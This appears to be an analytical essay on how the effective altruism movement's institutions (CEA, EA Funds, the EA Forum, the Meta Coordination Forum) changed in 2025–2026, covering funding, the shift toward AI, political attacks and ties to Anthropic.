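The Animal Welfare Fund has had the best results since the merger. According to Zach and Oscar, it raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. However, half of that year came before the merger, and EA Funds believes the fund raised more mainly because Karolina Sarek began leading it full-time and hired a strong team. The other funds' experience gives some support to this explanation, since they went through the same merger but were only maintaining basic operations in early 2026 while CEA looked for full-time leaders. CEA may still have helped the Animal Welfare Fund by taking on administration. By November 2026, seven of EA Funds' ten staff worked on animal welfare.

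By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to step back in August 2026 and close the fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says this was partly because other grantmakers had entered the field and the managers had other work they found more valuable. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, also described friction with CEA over some of the grants he was most excited about, which went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit CEA's limits.

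Parikh thought CEA was making a reasonable tradeoff, though not one he wanted to make. The merger wasn't the only cause, because Effective Ventures had reviewed grants in a similar way. Still, this is a drawback of combining functions, because a speculative grant that goes wrong is a bigger problem for an organization that also runs conferences for students than for a fund that expects most of its grants to fail.

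EA Funds replaced the closed fund with a new one under a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and gave it $0.9 million, about a quarter of the remaining money. The old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million and planned to distribute much of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka had just started.

Lightcone Commons lets funders share applications and evaluations while making their own funding decisions. Applicants apply once, several evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost. The first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million. The arrangement offers some of the efficiency of a central fund without giving one person the final decision, though a commenter pointed out that in such a small field, evaluators will often be judging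 friends and former colleagues.

Separation has also made one form of oversight easier to trust. In 2022, critics faulted Giving What We Can for recommending funds that belonged to the same legal charity. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* now lists the new fund without recommending it, because the organization hasn't evaluated it yet. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* schedules that evaluation for early 2027. Donors who don't want to wait, or who would rather not give through CEA, can give elsewhere, for example to the Emerging Challenges Fund described in Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

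### Cheaper ways to run the Forum

In May 2025 CEA's online team considered how it could run the Forum for less. Sarah Cheng, who led the team, described three possibilities in *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (2025) and stressed that this was mainly an exercise.

The first was to stop building new features and only fix what broke. Cheng thought this was plausible but feared that strong writers would move to Substack if the Forum fell too far behind.

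The second was to turn the Forum into a bulletin board, where organizations would post news and CEA would no longer run events or encourage discussion. People could still use it to find jobs, but Cheng expected the best contributors to leave, taking with them the comments that hold organizations to account and help newcomers learn.

The last option was to close the Forum and send everyone to Reddit's effective altruism page. CEA would save the cost of servers and engineers, but Reddit would control the site, and many users would probably not move. Cheng considered both of the more drastic options very unlikely, because each risked losing the community to save about three salaries.

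The EA Forum and the online team that runs it have modest budgets by CEA's standards. CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* puts the Forum's share of the team at the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, or about $600,000 a year plus overhead. *Sarah Cheng's quick takes* puts the whole team's budget at about $1.3 million, down from nearly $1.6 million in an earlier year.

One reader divided the cost by the roughly 240 hours people spent on the site each day and got $6.17 an hour, which he doubted users would pay. Another replied that the Forum's value lies in how much more good its readers do, which he estimated at $400 or more for each hour he spent there. The second reader is right about what to measure, but his figure depends on a very generous guess about his own lifetime impact.

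None of the three options would have given the Forum to another organization within the movement. The Forum has lost much of its capacity because CEA moved its staff to other projects, which CEA could not do if the Forum were independent. But an independent Forum would have to raise its own money and would lose some of the convenience of sharing staff with CEA. In 2025, for example, one employee handled the Forum's content and also spent about a week a month on CEA's newsletter. Volunteers probably couldn't make up for a shortage of staff. Anyone can already contribute to the Forum's code, but Cheng warned that it is hard to learn, and a commenter with experience of open-source projects said that volunteers rarely stay for long-term maintenance.

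The case for having one main site is stronger than the case for that site being the Forum. *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) argues that a central online space creates common knowledge, meaning that people learn something and know that others have learned it too. In a 2022 survey, 36% of highly engaged members said the online community had been important in getting them involved. But the post doubts that the Forum would be the obvious choice if every site started again with no users. An earlier site, Felicifia, once played a similar role, so the central meeting place can move, though probably no one can control when.

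### Grants to local groups

CEA has also changed how it supports city and national groups. In March 2026 it announced that EA Funds would take over evaluating Community Building Grants from CEA's groups team later that year. CEA wanted programs it could expand in a standard form, as it had done with regional conferences, but when it tried to write a common playbook for the groups, it found that the best ones worked in different ways and depended heavily on who led them. It concluded that most of the program's impact came from the money, so it kept the grants and dropped or handed over most of the other support.

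Some organizers had asked for more guidance, and CEA expected some difficulty recruiting and keeping good ones with less of it. CEA also acknowledged that groups might learn less from one another, and that the grantmaker's decisions might surprise them more often because they would talk to it less.

The new arrangement separates funding from advice, but the same person will probably now manage the grant budgets of both the groups team and the Infrastructure Fund. Both have given grants to local groups. CEA will keep the two budgets separate, but a group that this person wrongly rejects may have no second evaluator to try, although Community Building Grants were already closed to new applicants.

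### Why the umbrella broke up while CEA grew

Effective Ventures put projects with separate leaders and strategies into the same two charities, so they shared legal risks. This arrangement was most useful to young projects. As projects grew, they could afford their own lawyers and accountants, while the money and activity at risk in a shared charity increased. CEA, by contrast, puts its programs under one chief executive, who can move staff between them and use one program to recruit for another. Its leaders expected a larger CEA to do this better, and they had a funder willing to pay for it.

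The breakup of Effective Ventures also helped CEA grow. Projects that could operate independently left, while EA Funds, which might not have been able to, joined CEA. Trajan House, the Oxford office building, also became part of CEA in August 2025. CEA's head of finance used to do the same job at Effective Ventures, and the former general counsel of the American charity is now chief of staff for CEA's operations. The work of a central body still has to be done after it dissolves, and in this case much of it went to CEA, the largest organization that remained.

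Coefficient Giving had reason to support both changes, since a funder can reasonably want fewer projects exposed to one lawsuit and still prefer to deal with one accountable manager for conferences, courses and groups.

CEA makes speculative grants, manages a building and hosts thousands of people at events, so it now has some of the mix of activities that made Effective Ventures risky. Its new legal entities could limit how much of CEA a lawsuit over one grant would affect, but only if CEA keeps its savings in a different entity from its riskiest activities.

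## Coordinating a movement focused increasingly on AI

While Effective Ventures was breaking up and CEA was growing, more of the movement's attention went to AI, which makes a steward's job harder. CEA wants to act for effective altruism as a whole, but AI now overshadows the other causes in public, and many people who work on it belong to AI companies or specialist groups that don't depend on CEA.

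### Attention, careers and money

Robinson told AFP in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis but global health gets much more money, and that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He was probably right, though global health may not keep its funding lead for long.

Few people would dispute that the movement's emphasis has shifted toward AI. Olvera, who attended her first conference in 2017, complains that a movement that paid for bednets is now known for saying AI will kill everyone. She writes that many members don't believe this, including some who work on AI safety. Others have come to support the cause. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending October's EA Global, told AFP in the article published by eNCA that he had found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thought he had been totally wrong.

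The movement's leaders have favored AI less strongly than its public image suggests. At a private meeting of leaders in 2024, 25 people answered a survey about how the movement should divide its money over the next five years. On average, they wanted 26.8% to go to AI, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farmed animals, according to Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*. Their answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. The average for AI was close to that in a similar 2019 survey, while the averages for global health and farmed animals had risen by about half.

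In 2023, people invited to the same meeting wanted 47% of the movement's resources to go toward reducing the danger from advanced AI. But that survey covered resources of every kind, used different categories and had a different group of respondents, so the lower figure in 2024 doesn't show that leaders were losing interest.

These percentages describe what leaders wanted rather than what donors gave. The 2025 figures for effective giving fit Robinson's claim, since global health received about half of the money and the rest was split between AI and every other cause, though the data on AI spending are incomplete. Leaders, however, would on average have given more to AI than to global health, the reverse of what Robinson describes.

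The shift toward AI is hardest to measure in people's careers. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drawn by both the promise of AI and its dangers, but gives no count. The clearest sign of a shift is the career advice people get.

### CEA and 80,000 Hours choose differently

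Under its principles-first policy, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) promotes a way of comparing causes and leaves people to decide which to work on. It preferred this to "becoming an AI org" because it believes no other set of principles has as much potential to help with the world's most pressing problems.

80,000 Hours made the opposite choice in 2025, when it chose to focus on helping advanced AI go well. If AI will transform the world within a few years, advice that treats AI as one option among several may waste the time of people who could have helped. But an organization that has specialized in AI will have less to offer everyone else if that forecast is wrong. The movement is somewhat protected against either mistake because two of its largest organizations disagree, and it would lose that protection if a steward could set one policy for both.

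Some people expect effective altruism to fade away now that AI safety is a movement of its own, while others want it to return to causes such as global health and animal welfare. MacAskill proposed a compromise in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He wants effective altruists to help society through the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a person can). They would work on problems that AI safety has tended to neglect, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. The movement's general method is meant for choosing among unfamiliar problems like these, but focusing on them would make it harder to tell a journalist that effective altruism is about much more than AI.

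### How people coordinate work on AI

No organization assigns tasks to everyone working on AI safety. Funders probably shape the field the most, since they decide which groups can hire. Coefficient Giving has supported the work for years, and Scribner notes that it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Longview Philanthropy and the funders that use Lightcone Commons also make grants.

Specialist groups such as ML4Good and METR do much of the training and research. Kairos, a spin-out from CEA, now provides most of the support for university AI safety groups, according to a short post that appears with *ChristianKleineidam's quick takes*. Leaders at the 2024 meeting tended to agree that top universities should have separate groups for effective altruism and AI safety, and agreed even more strongly that AI safety should include many more people who aren't effective altruists.

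Staff at AI companies are a third influence. They know about models that outsiders haven't seen and can change a company's behavior from within, but they answer to their employers and often own shares in them. Some ties between the companies and the movement are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

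Anthropic's leaders don't describe the company as part of the movement. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, quote Daniela Amodei as saying, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". But Scribner reports that TIME found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Both accounts can be true, because people can bring their friends and beliefs to a company without making it part of a movement.

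### The Meta Coordination Forum

The Meta Coordination Forum, run by CEA, is the nearest thing the movement has to a leaders' meeting. It began in 2016 as the Leaders Forum and is invitation-only. According to *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, that year's event aimed to help key people in movement-building make better plans for the next two years. The agenda included settling who was responsible for which project. CEA did not focus on inviting prominent people from outside movement-building, so the forum was not designed to coordinate AI researchers or companies.

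Thirty-nine people attended the 2024 meeting near Santa Cruz, California, according to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post event summary*. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* names 31 guests, including Robinson, MacAskill, Hoeijmakers and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger. Others came from CEA's community health team and the Animal Welfare Fund. The themes were the movement's brand and funding, because attendees had called these two of its biggest challenges.

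The forum can't make decisions for the movement or its guests, and CEA doesn't treat the guest list as an official list of leaders. However, if Berger changes his mind about a grant program during a conversation there, that could matter more than a formal vote by hundreds of other members. In the 2023 survey, respondents rated how much their organizations deferred to others in setting priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4 for Coefficient Giving and 2.1 for CEA. CEA, which hosts the forum, therefore seemed to have much less influence on the guests than Coefficient Giving, which funds many of them.

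Some members object to letting guests keep their names private. One commenter argued that people who want to shape the movement should accept public scrutiny. Another replied that excluding guests who want anonymity would barely reduce their influence, since they exert much of it elsewhere, and CEA's organizers worried about losing useful guests. The objection is stronger when a guest has money at stake. One commenter imagined the movement promoting a lifestyle choice, then learning that a manufacturer who profited from it had attended the meeting. A guest who owns shares in an AI company could create the same problem.

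The published surveys also show mixed views on leadership. In 2023, respondents mildly agreed that there was a "leadership vacuum" that somebody needed to fill, but at least one thought it should stay unfilled and that leaders should be more open about how decentralized the movement was. In 2024, respondents rated leadership and strategy highest among the skills they wanted to recruit for, at 6.8 out of 7.

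Agreement that "we should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas" fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale between the two surveys. Rethink Priorities warns that this could reflect a difference in who attended rather than a change in opinion. The 2024 guests included people chosen for their knowledge of communications and fundraising, and 25 of them can't represent the views of thousands of effective altruists. The surveys are better evidence of what one influential group thought than of where the movement should go.

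### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, members of the Trump administration blamed effective altruism for spreading fear about AI. The Defense Department's research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the organizations advocating stricter AI rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

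Soon afterward, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. He portrayed effective altruism as a fringe collective and accused it of building "the AI-doom pipeline". He also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the network and called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

The marriages, jobs and grants the memo describes are real, and the same names come up repeatedly. But people in a network can disagree about what they want, and nobody in this one can give the others orders. Calling it one network also lets opponents dismiss an argument about AI by pointing to who funded the person making it. Forlini reports that attacking effective altruism has become a way to discredit wider concern about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks may not be working, since Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI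 posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Critics on the left also see a network, but accuse it of serving the industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. One spokesperson would struggle to answer both groups, since stressing the movement's independence from AI companies might reassure the left while confirming the right's belief that the movement wants to hold those companies back.

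Several people answered without waiting for CEA. Olvera published her essay on 8 October. Singer followed on 20 October, pointing out that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and arguing that effective altruists had been right to warn about AI a decade earlier. According to *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), MacAskill replied in The Economist, which had devoted a special issue to the movement.

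On the Forum, a conservative effective altruist complained in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* of a "real leadership vacuum" and said that defending the movement on social media felt like "a very lonely fight". CEA's media relations manager replied that her team was taking the situation seriously and invited him to email for details. Robinson's interview with AFP, in which he described the scrutiny as an opportunity to open up, appeared on 9 November, about eight weeks after the Defense Department's post. CEA may have done much more in private, but the thread offered little to members who wanted a steward to lead in public.

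They also disagreed about whether anyone should respond. Some thought answering would give insults more attention than they deserved. Bella Forristal found that visits to Wikipedia's page on effective altruism had risen less than during the 2023 dispute over OpenAI's board, and much less than after FTX collapsed. She acknowledged that people repeating a slogan on social media might never look up the movement, so the measure could miss much of the damage.

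A commenter who described EA Netherlands' experience of hiring communications help thought CEA should spend more on marketing and communications. He estimated that they took about 4% of CEA's 2025 spending, or $0.8–0.9 million, and suggested 10–15%. 80,000 Hours had spent about 11–16% of its budget on marketing since 2022. He would have taken most of the extra money from events, which mainly serve people who already know about effective altruism. His criticism is reasonable, since CEA has made the movement's reputation a priority, but its difficulty in hiring suggests that money alone wouldn't have fixed the problem by September.

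Hoeijmakers told AFP that effective altruism was attracting notice because it had become large enough to influence the world. He prefers that the movement have no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. The events of September support him in one respect, because Singer, Olvera and Robinson could each emphasize something different without first agreeing to a joint statement. Those events also show a disadvantage, which is that members may take weeks to reply to a politician's five-word description of the movement.

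Loose organization also makes the movement easier for critics to attack. Months before the September attacks, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, had become the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement launched by effective altruists. Kremer's group, Humans First, had called for careful regulation of AI. Sacks later used the same suspicion against the group. Leaders at the 2024 forum had agreed that most AI outreach should avoid presenting effective altruist ideas, which is sensible if the aim is to include people who don't share them. But if a campaign doesn't disclose important ties to effective altruism, opponents can present ordinary coalition-building as a plot.

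### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized the company's February decision to drop commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter.

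The center found willing people and published without needing CEA's approval or the Meta Coordination Forum's agreement. Two months after Trump's allies had treated Anthropic as the core of a single network spreading doom, people worried about AI risk were publicly attacking the company. They feared AI, as many of its staff did, but disagreed with them about whether building powerful AI was an acceptable way to make it safer.

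The next day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wanted humanists to lead instead. The statement is evidence against this argument if its organizers and some of its signers count as effective altruists, since the movement then isn't too compromised to criticize Anthropic. Otherwise, the criticism came from outside the movement, much as Williams would predict. Nobody can settle which is true without a membership list.

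CEA could not easily have organized such a statement, because it would have had to side against members who work at Anthropic. A principles-first organization has good reason not to make its conference attendees choose between employers. But if the movement relied on CEA to speak about AI, CEA would often say nothing on the movement's most divisive questions.

### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing puts more money at stake in these disagreements. Puel cites a TechCrunch estimate that up to $156 billion could go to philanthropy as a result. Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund due to receive 5% of the company's shares. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected the listing to bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism and thought people should worry about this.

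The $156 billion is an upper estimate, and donors may give it to opera houses or their old universities. But if a tenth of it went to causes that effective altruists favor, spread over ten years, that would be about $1.6 billion a year, close to the $2 billion that effective giving organizations directed in 2025. If most of the new money went to AI, Robinson's claim that global health gets much more than AI might soon be out of date. Global health and animal charities could also gain. The Animal Welfare Fund is already encouraging animal advocates to plan for more money after a recent influx.

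New donors would make the movement less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but their donations might all shrink at once if their wealth is in the same company. Suppose ten people each plan to give $10 million in Anthropic shares. If the price halves before they give, their total falls from $100 million to $50 million, just as it would with a single donor. Grantees that had hired staff expecting the full amount would lose funding they were counting on, as many FTX grantees did in 2022, even if nobody had committed fraud.

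Money could also make people reluctant to criticize Anthropic, even if no donor threatens them. A research group deciding whether to sign November's statement might hesitate because several of its likely donors own Anthropic shares. Torres and Williams are right to worry about this, but a donor's connection to Anthropic doesn't prove that the donor controls a grantee. Some of Anthropic's staff may want to fund its critics because they, too, want outsiders to check the company's work. The best evidence would be how funders treat grantees that oppose Anthropic.

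### Three ways to coordinate work on AI

The movement could ask CEA to coordinate AI work along with every other cause, create a separate body for AI safety, or keep relying on loose networks. The table compares their likely effects.

| | One steward for all causes | A separate AI safety body | Loose networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow when causes or members disagree | Faster on technical questions, slow on disputes about AI companies | Fast for groups acting alone, slow for a joint reply |
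| Influence of AI company money | Could spread to conferences and groups for every cause | Strong, because many natural donors work in AI | Varies by group, but many may share the same donors |
| Other causes | Keep a common home but risk AI crowding them out | Have more control over their own work but may lose recruits | Depend on their own leaders and funders |
| Political attack | One clear target that can also answer | AI body takes most of the criticism, though opponents may still blame the movement | No single target, but hidden ties look suspicious |

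A single steward is better placed to defend effective altruism's name, because the whole movement shares that name and someone needs to be ready to explain it. CEA can do this without deciding how fast AI should develop or which companies are safe. Giving CEA those decisions would slow them down and make malaria charities share the blame for positions on AI that they never took.

A separate body for AI safety could bring in conservatives, computer scientists and others with no interest in effective altruism, as most leaders at the 2024 forum wanted. It could share warnings about dangerous AI behavior and help groups avoid duplicating one another's work. But it would struggle to represent both Anthropic's staff and the people who signed November's statement. If its budget came mainly from AI company shares, its claims to be independent would be hard to believe. Coefficient Giving could pay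 instead, but that would give its dominant funder even more influence.

Loose networks allowed the Center for AI Safety to act quickly and will allow others to disagree with it just as quickly. They work less well when one group's mistake affects everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse, or when no particular group is responsible for a problem. The attack in September was on the whole movement, which is why so many people asked where CEA was.

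It is probably best to keep loose networks for taking positions on AI, create a small separate body to share safety information, and leave CEA to explain effective altruism to the public. The new body should not speak for the whole field, because the signers of November's statement and the staff of Anthropic would not agree on what it should say. It would need funding from several sources that don't all depend on AI companies' share prices.

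Disclosure could improve before anyone creates a new body. CEA could ask everyone at the next Meta Coordination Forum to list their employer and any large holdings in AI companies, and Coefficient Giving and other funders could publish the same information about staff who assess AI grants. Some people would probably decline an invitation on those terms, but other members of the movement have particular reason to know when someone with millions of dollars in Anthropic shares attends.
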